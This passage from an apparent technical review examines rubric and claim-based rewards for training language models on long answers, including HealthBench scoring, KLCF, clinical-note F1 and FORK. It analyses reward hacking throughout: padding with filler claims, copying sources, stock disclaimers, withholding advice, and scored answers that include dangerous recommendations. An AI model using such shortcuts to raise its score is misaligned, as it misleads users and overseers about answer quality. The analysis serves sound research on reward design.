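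A target number of claims can also change how a model writes. Amatya and colleagues retrained a small Gemma model with FactAlign's method, which scores answers by F1@100. The average answer shrank from 705 to 593 words, but claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0. Unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones, and the average F1@100 fell from 0.428 to 0.401. This run left out the general training data FactAlign normally mixes in, so it is not a fair test of the full method. It does show why someone tracking only word count could miss an increase in claims.

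### Rewarding particular facts

A reward for coverage is less likely to encourage filler if it counts only facts that belong in the answer. Those facts are unusually easy to identify for clinical notes, because the conversation between doctor and patient contains everything the note should say. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to extract a list of claims from each conversation. The reward is ten times the F1 score, with recall measured against that list and precision against the conversation.

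They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 800 conversations, with three attempts at each note. On conversations held back from training, precision rose from 84.4% to 89.9% and recall from 64.6% to 69.2%. On ACI-Bench, a separate collection, precision rose from 88.6% to 90.8% and recall from 65.2% to 69.7%. GPT-5 compared the trained model's notes with the originals and more often preferred the trained model's for completeness and brevity, but rated the two about equally on factuality.

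One version of the reward gave no points to any note with an F1 below 0.6. Training compares the three attempts, so this cut-off greatly exaggerates small differences near the threshold. Two notes with scores of 0.59 and 0.61 would normally earn 5.9 and 6.1, but with the cut-off they earn 0 and 6.1. If all three attempts fall below 0.6, all earn zero and the model learns nothing from that conversation.

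The cut-off made little difference to the final scores. The model reached an F1 of 0.780 after two rounds of training with the cut-off, compared with 0.782 after three rounds without it. Jhaveri and colleagues take this as a sign of faster learning, but the comparison doesn't include the score after two rounds without the cut-off. The untrained model averaged 0.73, so most of its notes were probably already above the threshold.

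Open questions come with no such conversation, so KLCF, the method in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, builds a list of facts from the model's own answers instead. The untrained model answers each question eight times. A checker compares the claims in those answers with Wikipedia, and the researchers keep the supported ones, leaving out duplicates and minor details. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this gave about 11 facts per question.

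During training, the reward for an answer is mainly a weighted sum of three scores. Recall is the share of the list that the answer gets right. Precision on the list falls when the answer contradicts it, but not when facts are missing. The third score is the average truthfulness of all the answer's claims, which a separate model estimates without searching for evidence. Smaller terms cover general quality, format and excessive length. The researchers varied the three main weights while training Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki is a set of long-answer questions based on Wikipedia, with recall measured against a target of 32 supported claims.

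| Weights (recall, list precision, truthfulness) | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone raised precision but nearly halved recall. Rewarding only the list slightly lowered precision, because the reward did little to discourage errors about anything not on the list. Rewarding both raised precision without reducing coverage. The very high win rates call for some caution, because answers grew from about 100 to 700 tokens during training and the judge's instructions favoured comprehensiveness.

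KLCF weakens the incentive to add filler but doesn't remove it. With 11 facts on the list and a weight of 1/4 on recall, covering one more fact adds about 0.023 to the reward. If an answer has 20 claims with an average truthfulness of 0.85, an extra irrelevant claim with a truthfulness of 0.95 adds only about 0.002, roughly a tenth as much. In the three-part reward, by contrast, the factuality and detail terms score a relevant fact and a filler claim the same way. The researchers did not count filler claims, so there is no direct evidence of how well KLCF discourages them.

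The list is also limited to what the untrained model said in eight attempts, so a fact missing from all eight earns nothing for recall, however important it is. KLCF can teach a model to express more of what it knows, but not what else a good answer should include.

### Which term carries the incentive?

The term that a model can raise most easily has the most influence, and it may not be the one with the largest weight. In the three-part reward, factuality has ten times the weight of relevance, but that matters mainly because a model can raise factuality with easy, true claims. If the checker counted only relevant claims, the same weight would encourage quite different behavior. A relevance bonus of 0.1 raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% in the original experiment, but was later too small to offset a larger reward for detail.

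The form of the factuality term also affects which shortcuts the model can take. When the reward is the share of supported claims, a model can dilute its errors with filler or leave out doubtful claims. Under an all-or-nothing reward, filler doesn't help, so the model can only leave claims out, which is consistent with the shorter answers that Wang and colleagues saw. But rewarding the share of supported claims does not always lead to padding. Pham and colleagues' model, which could copy from retrieved passages, learned to write much shorter answers under such a reward, because copying a sentence was even easier than writing a filler claim.

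For the same reason, what a detail term counts matters as well as its weight. Counting all claims rewards invented ones, counting only supported claims rewards filler, and counting facts on a list rewards relevance only as far as the list is good. Training on clinical notes had the best list and showed the fewest signs of gaming, but it also started from a model that already did well and used only a few hundred conversations.

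Other parts of training can matter more than all of these terms. In Amatya and colleagues' shared comparison, reinforcement learning and preference training changed long-form precision and F1@K by less than three points beyond the effect of the imitation stage. The model trained on the three-part reward lost 18 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions about common misconceptions, but nearly all of that loss happened during imitation. Researchers therefore need to test the model just before reinforcement learning, as well as the original model, to find out what a reward teaches.

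## What do negative points deter, and what do they leave free?

Rubrics can discourage mistakes directly, with criteria that subtract points when an answer contains something harmful or wrong. Precision counts every unsupported claim equally, whereas a negative criterion covers only a fault that the rubric's writer anticipated. It can deduct many points for that fault, but an answer still loses none for unlisted errors or padding.

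### How HealthBench takes points off

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, gives each criterion a value between −10 and +10. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of these criteria. An answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

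*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the scoring rule as pseudocode. The grader adds up the values of all the criteria an answer meets, including the negative ones, and divides by the total of the positive values. Avoiding a fault therefore earns nothing, and an answer can score below zero.

Suppose a rubric for the parent's question about a child's fever has four positive criteria and two negative ones. An answer earns 10 points for listing the signs that call for a doctor, 8 for giving the right dose of a fever medicine, 7 for advising plenty of fluids, and 5 for explaining how to take a temperature. It loses 8 points for recommending aspirin and 5 for recommending an ice bath. The last column of the table shows a different rule, explained below, that gives credit for avoided faults.

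| Answer | Points | HealthBench rule | Credit for avoided faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Focused: doctor and dose only | 18 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Focused, plus ten irrelevant true sentences | 18 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Scattershot: all four positives, plus aspirin | 22 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Scattershot, plus aspirin and ice bath | 17 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Aspirin and ice bath only | −13 | −0.43 | 0 |

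The scattershot answer recommends aspirin, which is dangerous here, and still beats the safe, focused answer, because it gains 12 points from the two extra positive criteria and loses only 8 for the aspirin. Even with HealthBench's maximum penalty of 10, it would score 0.67. It falls behind only when it also recommends the ice bath. If the model is sure to recommend aspirin and recommends the ice bath with probability r, its expected score is (22 − 5r) / 30, which is above the focused answer's 0.60 as long as r is below 0.8.

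The ten irrelevant sentences change nothing, unless the evaluator also applies HealthBench's separate length adjustment.

Some negative criteria penalize omissions, so they reward adding content. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces part of a HealthBench rubric for a question about neck pain, in which an answer loses 5 points if it does not advise seeking help when certain symptoms appear or get worse. Ravichandran and colleagues give a stronger example, about a patient with haemophilia whose bleeding won't stop. An answer earns 10 points if its first sentence or two tell the user to call for help, and loses 10 if it fails to direct them to emergency help. One early sentence can therefore earn 10 points and avoid losing another 10, which raises the score by 0.8 because 25 positive points are available.

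### Is there a floor under each answer?

Published accounts differ on how to treat scores below zero. In Ravichandran and colleagues' pseudocode, any answer with a negative score gets zero. But *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which describes its method as the official one, lets single conversations score below zero and only raises the average to zero if it is negative. Agnoli and colleagues and the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) do the same, as does *InclusionMed* (2026) for HealthBench Professional, a related test.

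*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) sets no minimum score and reports averages of −0.1 and −13.0 out of 100 for two open search models. Those models were built for short factual questions, so penalties for omissions may partly explain their low scores.

Most of these accounts therefore apply the floor to the average score. If Ravichandran and colleagues did apply a floor to each answer, their product had an advantage, because they compared it with other models' published scores, and a floor on each answer can raise the average but not lower it.

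In the haemophilia example, the answer gains 7 points for mentioning fluids but loses 10 for omitting emergency help, so it scores −3/25, or −0.12. Suppose it also made a dangerous recommendation worth −8. Its score would then fall to −0.44. If each answer's score had a floor of zero, the answer would score zero with or without the recommendation, so the extra danger would add no penalty. The floor also makes bad answers harder to see in an average. Scores of 0.60 and −0.44 average 0.08, but if the second counts as zero, the average is 0.30.

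In training, a floor at zero can remove the signal altogether, as the cut-off in the clinical-notes reward can. When every attempt at a hard question scores zero or less, all of them get the same reward, even if some are far more dangerous than others. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes a cap on penalties with a similar effect, because once an answer reaches the cap, further faults don't change its reward.

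### Does it help to reward avoided faults?

Mahmoud and colleagues instead give an answer credit for each positive criterion it meets and each negative criterion it avoids, then divide by the total of all the values, ignoring their signs. In the fever example that total is 43, so an empty answer gets 13/43, or 0.30, for recommending neither aspirin nor an ice bath.

Paying for silence looks like a serious flaw, but it makes no difference when training compares answers to the same question. If P is the total of the positive values, N the total of the negative ones without their signs, and S the HealthBench score, the new score is

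(P × S + N) / (P + N)

P and N are the same for every answer to a question, so the ranking stays the same and all the gaps shrink by the same factor, here 30/43. GRPO, the training algorithm that Mahmoud and colleagues used, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. This removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards, so the model gets the same training signal under either rule.

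Deducting points for faults and giving credit for avoiding them are no longer equivalent when scores have a floor at zero. Under HealthBench's rule with that floor, the answer that recommends only aspirin and an ice bath ties with the empty answer. When avoided faults earn credit, the aspirin answer scores 0 and the empty answer scores 0.30, so training can still use the difference.

Crediting avoided faults can also change which model has the higher average over many questions, because it reduces the influence of questions with many negative points. Suppose model A leads by 0.10 on the fever question and model B leads by 0.08 on a question with no negative criteria. A has the higher average under HealthBench's rule. With credit for avoided faults, A's lead on the fever question shrinks to 0.07, so B has the higher average.

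Mahmoud and colleagues scored 11 versions of a model on HealthBench, first under the original rule and then with credit for avoided faults. Both rules ranked the versions in the same order, but the relative improvement from the untrained model to the best version was much smaller with the credit. The score rose from 0.212 to 0.314 (48%) under the original rule, and from 0.474 to 0.545 (15%) with credit for avoided faults.

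In the same experiment, the negative points did little to expose padding. After training on RubricHub, the model scored 0.308 on HealthBench under the original rule. But on a scale of 1 to 7, judges without a rubric rated its HealthBench answers 1.38 points lower than the untrained model's for conciseness, 0.42 lower for factual correctness, and 0.24 lower overall. The share of absence-based criteria that the answers met barely changed (71.2% to 70.9%), so the gain in HealthBench score came from including more of the content the rubrics rewarded.

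### When is a risky statement worth adding?

Suppose a statement has a chance p of meeting a positive criterion worth g points and a chance q of meeting a negative criterion worth c points. Adding it raises the expected score if

p × g > q × c

The earlier formula treated every claim as either a hit or a miss, so the two chances added up to one. With a rubric, most statements neither earn nor lose points. A tip with a 10% chance of earning 5 points and a 4% chance of losing 8 is worth adding, because its expected gain of 0.5 points is more than its expected loss of 0.32, even though it will probably earn nothing. If the rubric's writer did not foresee a particular error, the chance of losing points for it, q, is zero however false the statement is, so including the statement raises the model's expected score if it has any chance of earning points.

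A negative criterion also applies only once. An answer that recommends aspirin in five places loses the same 8 points as one that recommends it once. Under a broad criterion such as "contains incorrect medical information", an answer loses the full amount for its first error and nothing for any others.

Some schemes score an error lower than an omission. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) does so on three of its five dimensions. Meeting a criterion earns its full points, leaving it out earns zero, and getting it wrong loses half its points. The break-even probability is 0.5 / 1.5, so a model should answer whenever it has more than a one in three chance of being right. The total for each dimension can't fall below zero, so once an answer has lost enough points, further wrong guesses don't lower its score.

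### A flat fine for every unsupported claim

Instead of listing faults in advance, an evaluator can check every claim, give one point for each supported claim and subtract L points for each unsupported one. The earlier formula, c / (g + c), then gives a break-even probability of

L / (1 + L)

The table applies three fines to the running example of forty possible claims.

| Claims made | L = 0.25 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
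|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 15.6 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 18.8 | 12.0 | −6.0 |
| 40 | 17.5 | 4.0 | −32.0 |

The break-even probabilities are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.75, so the model should make thirty, twenty and ten claims respectively. In this example, any fine between about 0.82 and 2.33 leads to twenty claims, because the probability that a claim is supported drops sharply from one group to the next.

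Unlike the thresholds for precision and F1@K, this one doesn't depend on the rest of the answer, so a weak model has no more reason to guess than a strong one.

Used on its own, the flat penalty encourages padding even more than a rubric does. Ten irrelevant true sentences could add ten points, whereas they would add nothing to a HealthBench score. An evaluator could avoid this by awarding points only for rubric criteria and penalizing unsupported claims separately. Filler would then earn nothing, but the penalty would barely deter it, because a claim with a 0.98 chance of being supported would lose only 0.02 points on average at L = 1.

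The penalty also depends on which claims count as unsupported. With L = 1 and the rates that Song and colleagues' annotators found, a hundred claims would score about 10 if the penalty covers both inconclusive and contradicted claims, but about 52 if it covers only contradicted ones.

### How many mistakes do rubrics anticipate?

The RubricHub sample that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed has about 26 criteria per question, but little of the weight is on things an answer should leave out. All the weights in their training data were positive, so an answer could never lose points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* similarly reports that, of the four kinds of task in its training data, only science had rubrics with negative weights. The other three had 27 to 32 positive criteria per question.

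HealthBench is more balanced. Agnoli and colleagues used its rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. For 3,474 questions, the rubrics contained 28,962 criteria on content to show and 12,218 on content to avoid, or about 8.3 and 3.5 per question. Negative criteria were therefore 30% of the total, compared with the 22.5% that Mahmoud and colleagues found for absence-based criteria. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 30% is a share of criteria and the 22.5% is a share of weight, and because some negative criteria penalize omissions.

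Even with 3.5 negative criteria per question, many mistakes go unlisted. Physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim for 2,065 of the questions, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained one. The rubrics for the other 1,409 questions included no such claim, so this check could not detect any in their overviews.

A broad accuracy criterion is a poor substitute for specific ones. When the rubric included a general criterion requiring no factually incorrect information, 93.4% of the overviews passed it, but 28% of those also made a claim that physicians had specifically warned against. Some of those claims may have been misleading or unsafe without being strictly false, but the grader, GPT-4.1, probably found errors more easily when a criterion described what to look for.

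Of the points that overviews lost on accuracy, 89% were for missing content and 11% for stated errors. This suggests that a model trained on these rubrics would learn to say more, because that would be the easiest way to score higher despite the thousands of negative criteria.

### Do bigger penalties for unsafe advice help?

Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar (2026), in *WHBench*, avoid some of the dependence on foresight by using the same 23 criteria for all 47 of their questions on women's health. Each criterion has its own reward and penalty. Avoiding unsafe recommendations earns 6 points and failing to avoid them costs 5, while a formatting criterion earns 2 or costs 1. Raw scores run from −58 to +92, and the final percentage is

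(raw score + 58) / 150 × 100

A well-formatted but dangerous answer can still score well under this scoring, although Maurya and colleagues say it cannot. An answer that fails only the criterion on unsafe recommendations loses 11 of the 150 points and scores 92.7%. If it also fails the criterion on unsafe omissions, it scores 86.7%. Both scores are above the 80% that counts as "correct".

The penalties have little effect because almost every criterion is either passed or failed. Earning 6 or losing 5 is then equivalent to earning 11 or nothing, so the penalty only adds weight to the criterion. The five safety criteria account for 26% of the positive points and 28% of the full range, so the unequal penalties increase safety's weight only slightly.

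The same problem appears in the results, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had nearly equal overall scores (67.1% and 66.8%), but 27.0% of Claude's answers and 47.5% of GPT's failed at least one of the two criteria on unsafe recommendations and omissions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the main judge, which calls for some caution, although GPT-5.4 as second judge ranked the models similarly (a correlation of 0.916). Maurya and colleagues report these harm rates next to the overall scores, and the rates are much more informative than the penalties. A stricter option is to give zero to any answer with a safety error, as Med Evidence Bench does.

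None of the 23 criteria charges for length. The clinicians' reference answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500.

### One general criterion against padding

A rubric writer can't list every irrelevant sentence, but can add a general criterion against irrelevance. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) did this after models in early experiments learned to satisfy automatically written checklists by producing an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100, that the answer address the request without excessive or off-topic information and in a tone that suits the context.

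Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these checklists raised its score on all five benchmarks in the study. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to general requests, its win rate rose from 33.5% to 36.2%. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for longer answers, rose from 36.2% to 37.1%. These gains don't suggest much padding, but the paper reports no run without the extra requirement, so we can't tell how much that requirement helped.

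Combining two demands in one criterion may also weaken it. Mahmoud and colleagues examined criteria that their graders had wrongly marked as met, and in 36% of these cases the answer had satisfied only some parts of a multi-part requirement.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) test this more directly in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. They trained the same starting model on human-written rubrics, with and without the general requirements from the checklist paper. They also tried their own method, OnlineRubrics, which writes new criteria during training. The figures below are win rates on AlpacaEval.

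| Training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| With general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| With OnlineRubrics, compared with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| With OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous version | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Human-written rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16 points but did not change the length-controlled win rate, which suggests that the gain came mostly from longer answers. Adding the general requirements lowered the ordinary win rate by 2 points and raised the length-controlled one by 2.3, as one would expect if the requirements discouraged padding. However, adding them also lowered the score on held-out human rubrics from 61.0 to 59.4.

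### Writing criteria as new faults appear

Giving more weight to a rubric's existing absence-based criteria did not work in the FORK experiments. OnlineRubrics adds new criteria instead. At each training step, it pairs answers from the current model with answers from the original model or the previous version. Another model, o3-mini, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't yet cover and turns them into criteria, usually about eight per question.

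Rezaei and colleagues give an example of a rubric that doesn't penalize padding. For a question about testing for carbon dioxide, it gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that calcium carbonate is slightly soluble in acidic conditions, which is true but unnecessary, and still gets full marks. Comparing it with a more concise answer could expose the padding.

The new criteria all have positive weights, even those about faults, such as one for avoiding "over-specification and over-enumeration". As with Mahmoud and colleagues' rule, this doesn't affect how answers to the same question compare.

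OnlineRubrics had the highest win rates in the table. Compared with the untrained model, it raised the ordinary win rate by 24 or 25 points but the length-controlled one by only 2 or 3. Its length-controlled win rate is also barely higher than that of the general requirements, which need no comparisons during training. The new criteria probably made answers better in other ways, but there is little sign that they stopped answers from getting longer.

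Criteria written from one pair of answers can also create new demands. In an example from *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), the task is to identify which of four numbers is prime, and a proposed criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps. The criterion seemed useful at first, because editing an answer to violate it removed the whole explanation and made the answer worse. The researchers then split a one-step explanation into two steps. The judge did not rate the new version as better, so they rejected the criterion. Without that second test, training would have rewarded an unnecessary step.

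In *DR Tulu*, Shao and colleagues train a model to search for sources and write reports, using some explicitly negative criteria. GPT-4.1 reads several of the model's reports on the same question and writes positive criteria for their strengths and negative ones for bad habits. One such habit is copying retrieved text word for word, which makes citations look accurate. Pham and colleagues found similar copying. After each round, the researchers delete criteria on which all the reports score the same and keep those that best separate the reports.

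Removing these evolving criteria lowered average performance by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. That comparison removes the positive and negative criteria together, so it can't show what the negative ones contributed. The deletion rule can also remove criteria that are still useful. If every report on a question is equally padded, a criterion against padding doesn't separate them and gets deleted. If training eliminates a fault, the criterion against it is deleted too, and the fault can then return unpenalized until a new criterion is written.

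### What fines encourage a model to leave out

When a wrong statement loses points and an omission doesn't, a model can score best by withholding useful advice. Suppose that giving the right dose of a child's fever medicine earns 8 points and giving a wrong one loses 10. The break-even probability is 10/18, so a model that is 55% sure of the dose will score better on average by leaving it out and telling the parent to ask a pharmacist. That may be sensible during the day, but it helps less at night, when pharmacies may be closed. A model that can't see the rubric might also learn to avoid naming doses even when it is sure of them. None of the studies of negative criteria described here measured how often this happens.

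HealthBench's penalties for omissions discourage this kind of silence, but they can encourage stock warnings. "See a doctor if this gets worse" is easy to add to any answer and rarely counts as an error. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training run, where such warnings earned points, the share of safety-disclaimer criteria that answers met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest gain of any type of criterion. The share met for specific factual statements, which are harder to get right, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

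A model can also replace a penalized fault with one that isn't penalized, as Pham and colleagues' model did when it switched from copying to writing empty sentences. Negative points for recommending aspirin could have the same effect, since they give a model no reason to avoid another unsuitable drug that the rubric's writer overlooked.

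## Can a rubric reward charge for unneeded content?

Negative points deter only the faults that a rubric's writer thought of. Ryu and colleagues propose a reward called FORK that penalizes every sentence unless it is correct and helps to meet one of the rubric's criteria, so nobody has to foresee what the padding will look like. Training on FORK produced much shorter answers than training on coverage alone, and they met nearly as many criteria. But no rubric lists everything a reader needs, so FORK also penalizes useful content that the rubric's writer forgot.

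### How a sentence earns its place

A language model first splits the answer into units of about one sentence each and discards greetings, headings and transitions. The grader then marks the criteria as usual, which gives the answer's recall.

For each criterion the answer meets, the grader lists every sentence that supplies part of what the criterion requires. Sentences that only touch on the topic are not listed. Each criterion has one unit of credit, split equally among the listed sentences, so if four are listed, each gets 0.25. A sentence listed under several criteria gets the sum of its shares.

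Suppose an answer to the parent's question about a child's fever has eight sentences. One gives the dose of a fever medicine, four each name a sign that calls for a doctor, two recommend plenty of fluids in different words, and one describes the invention of the thermometer. The dose sentence gets a credit of 1.00, each sign sentence 0.25, each fluids sentence 0.50, and the thermometer sentence 0. The criteria's weights don't affect these credits. Listing the signs was worth 10 points in the fever rubric and recommending fluids 7, but in both cases the sentences that address the criterion split one unit of credit.

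The grader then reads the question, the sentences and their credits, but not the rubric, and sets a threshold for this answer. A question that calls for a list can justify a low threshold, because a list spreads one point over many sentences. At 0.25, only the thermometer sentence fails, while at 0.30 all four warning signs fail too. Under the training prompt, the grader must also remove duplicates, such as the second sentence on fluids here. It has to name the earlier sentence that makes the same point, and if it is unsure, it keeps the later one. With a threshold of 0.25 and the duplicate removed, six of the eight sentences count as needed.

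In a separate check for factual correctness, the grader relies on its own knowledge instead of a search. It marks a sentence as incorrect if any claim in it is wrong, or if a true fact doesn't apply to the situation in the question. It judges hedged sentences the same way, because saying that a treatment "may" help still asserts an effect. This keeps hedged guesses from escaping the check, as some claim-splitting prompts allow.

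Precision is the share of sentences that are both needed and correct, and the reward combines it with recall:

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1 this is the ordinary F1 score, and a higher β gives recall more weight. The F1 reward for clinical notes had a similar form, but it counted any claim that was true to the conversation toward precision.

### When is another sentence worth adding?

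Suppose an answer has 20 sentences, 12 of them good (needed and correct), and a recall of 0.50. The table shows how F1 changes when the model adds more sentences.

| Addition | Good sentences | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 of 20 | 0.600 | 0.50 | 0.545 |
| Five unneeded sentences | 12 of 25 | 0.480 | 0.50 | 0.490 |
| Five sentences, one of them good | 13 of 25 | 0.520 | 0.55 | 0.535 |
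| The good sentence alone | 13 of 21 | 0.619 | 0.55 | 0.582 |

A coverage reward would increase by 0.05 for either of the last two additions, so it would not discourage the model from including the four useless sentences. Under F1, adding all five sentences would leave the score unchanged only if recall rose to 0.574.

The model writes without access to the rubric, so whether a sentence will count is uncertain. In this example, adding a sentence that could lift recall to 0.55 raises the score by 0.037 if the sentence counts and lowers it by 0.012 if it doesn't. The sentence is worth adding if it has at least about a one in four chance of counting.

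That is a low bar, and it is low for the same reason as in F1@K. Suppose all M criteria have equal weight and each good sentence meets exactly one of them. An answer with C sentences, S of them good, then has a precision of S / C and a recall of S / M, and F1 simplifies to

2S / (C + M)

which is F1@K with the number of criteria as the target. The break-even probability is again half the current score.

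Suppose the probabilities in the running example are the chances that each sentence is both needed and correct, and the rubric has 26 criteria, about the average in the RubricHub sample. The FORK score is then about 0.53 after ten sentences, 0.72 after twenty, 0.75 after thirty and 0.67 after forty. The model should write thirty sentences, even though ten of them are more likely than not to be unneeded or wrong. So FORK doesn't penalize guessing much more than F1@K does, but it gives credit only for sentences that are needed as well as correct. For example, a true remark about the history of the telescope raises F1@K until the answer reaches its target, but lowers the FORK score unless the rubric includes it.

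### What happened in training

Ryu and colleagues trained the same model as Mahmoud and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same medical questions. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B graded the answers during training. GPT-5.4 graded the final answers, judging directly whether each sentence was needed, rather than calculating credits.

FORK was compared with several other rewards. OnlineRubrics adds criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers. Another reward adds two general criteria to every rubric, that every part of the answer is needed and that every claim is correct. A third has the grader raise the weights of absence-based criteria, sometimes several-fold. With holistic preference, the grader compares the new answer with the untrained model's on coverage, correctness and whether the content is needed, without using individual criteria. It gives 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie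 and 0 for a loss.

The table shows results on the medical test questions, with HealthBench in the last column. Win rates are measured against the untrained model, using a judge that is given no rubric.

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | F1 | Win rate | Characters | HealthBench win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 26.3% | – | 2,432 | – |
| Standard coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 26.4% | 3.1% | 9,195 | 7.1% |
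| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 28.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 | 22.1% |
| Two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 28.4% | 4.3% | 8,457 | 18.5% |
| Reweighted absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 25.7% | 8.5% | 9,106 | 6.3% |
| Holistic preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 31.3% | 65.4% | 3,584 | 71.6% |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 37.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 | 74.1% |

FORK's answers were less than half as long as those from the standard reward and had twice the precision. FORK's win rate was 68.0%, compared with 3.1% for the standard reward. The paper's abstract understates this gain because it gives the starting point as 10.6%, which is the win rate of OnlineRubrics. FORK gave up some coverage, raising recall by 9.9 points compared with 13.1 for the standard reward.

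The two general criteria barely helped, probably because an answer that has already failed a broad criterion loses nothing more for further padding. FORK applies its penalty per sentence, so a slightly padded answer scores higher than a badly padded one.

FORK's answers were still 45% longer than the untrained model's, and the judge's score for conciseness fell from 5.58 to 4.49 on the 1–7 scale. Factual correctness hardly changed, from 4.90 to 4.81. Completeness rose from 4.83 to 5.73, safety from 5.46 to 6.06, and overall quality from 4.94 to 5.20. FORK seems to have prevented most of the accuracy loss that coverage training causes, without making the model more accurate than it was at the start.

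The sample answers show what the longer ones contained. When a user asked whether allergies cause coughing and which medicine might help, the model trained on coverage answered, signed off as "Qwen", and started again under a new heading several times. On a calculus problem, it found the right answer, added a verification step that contradicted it, and kept the original answer. FORK's answers to the same questions had neither the restarts nor the contradictory check.

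On science questions, with β = 1.25, FORK's win rate was 61.5%, compared with 38.6% for the standard reward and 42.5% with the two general criteria. Average length fell from 4,453 to 3,038 characters, and recall fell from 31.4% to 30.4%. Recall dropped more on ResearchQA, a separate set of research questions, from 64.4% with the standard reward to 58.9% with FORK. The untrained model's recall there was 48.3%, so FORK kept about two thirds of the standard reward's gain. FORK's win rate on ResearchQA was 67.1%, compared with 16.1% for the standard reward.

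### How much should recall count?

Setting β to 1.25 on the medical questions removed the loss of coverage. Recall rose to 35.8%, as high as under the standard reward, and precision fell to 49.0%. The trained model met 34.9% of presence-based criteria, up from 20.3% before training, and 42.9% of absence-based criteria, up from 40.4%. Training with the standard reward had lowered the absence-based share to 37.2%.

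Raising β further, to 2, put more weight on recall but made answers less precise and no more complete, with recall at 35.5% and precision at 43.6%. Ryu and colleagues don't determine which value is best.

They also tried a plain average of precision and recall, which gave a precision of 55.3% but a recall of only 26.2%. This is unsurprising, because an average lets a model make up for each lost point of recall with one point of precision. An answer with only six good sentences and a recall of 0.25 averages 0.625, higher than the 0.55 for the original twenty-sentence answer in the example above. Under F1, the short answer scores 0.40 and the long one 0.545.

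### Does the credit system matter?

Much of the improvement comes from adding any precision term. In a simpler version of FORK, the grader sees the rubric and decides directly whether each sentence is needed. This version raised the win rate from the standard reward's 3.1% to 44.0%, and the credit system raised it to 68.0%. When GPT-5.4 measured precision using the simpler version's own prompt, FORK still scored higher, at 53.2% against 47.7%, which is good evidence that credits help.

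How the answer was split mattered less. With line breaks instead of sentences, the simpler version had a win rate of 37.8% and its answers averaged 5,775 characters, compared with 4,312 characters with sentences.

Lists of prohibitions did worse than judging every sentence. One variant used rules written for each question before training, based on a comparison of an untrained model's answer with a padded one, and its win rate was 20.7%. Another used new rules written at every training step, and its win rate was 14.3%. Both variants also checked each sentence for correctness, so the rules were probably the weaker part. Like negative criteria, the rules penalize only the kinds of padding that someone has already described.

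### How much do the win rates depend on the judge?

Holistic preference, which doesn't split answers into sentences, came within three points of FORK's win rate on both medical test sets, with answers of almost the same length. If the judge compared answers to all 1,391 RubricHub test questions, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a gap of 2.6 points could easily be chance. FORK's clearer advantage is its recall, which was 5 points higher. FORK also did well on a test that resembles the training used for holistic preference, which rewards a model for beating the untrained one in a direct comparison.

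The judge prompt makes a much bigger difference. The main prompt, from Mahmoud and colleagues, has the judge score conciseness and relevance and warns against long lists with errors. Ryu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a prompt from Rezaei and colleagues, which has the judge consider depth and level of detail, although it also tells the judge to ignore length.

| Training reward | RubricHub, main prompt | RubricHub, second prompt | HealthBench, main prompt | HealthBench, second prompt |
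|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic preference | 65.4% | 80.8% | 71.6% | 89.4% |
| Need judged directly | 44.0% | 84.6% | 63.4% | 87.3% |
| Rules written before training | 20.7% | 88.6% | 32.6% | 80.3% |
| Rules written during training | 14.3% | 65.2% | 14.0% | 53.4% |
| FORK (β = 1) | 68.0% | 84.8% | 74.1% | 88.6% |

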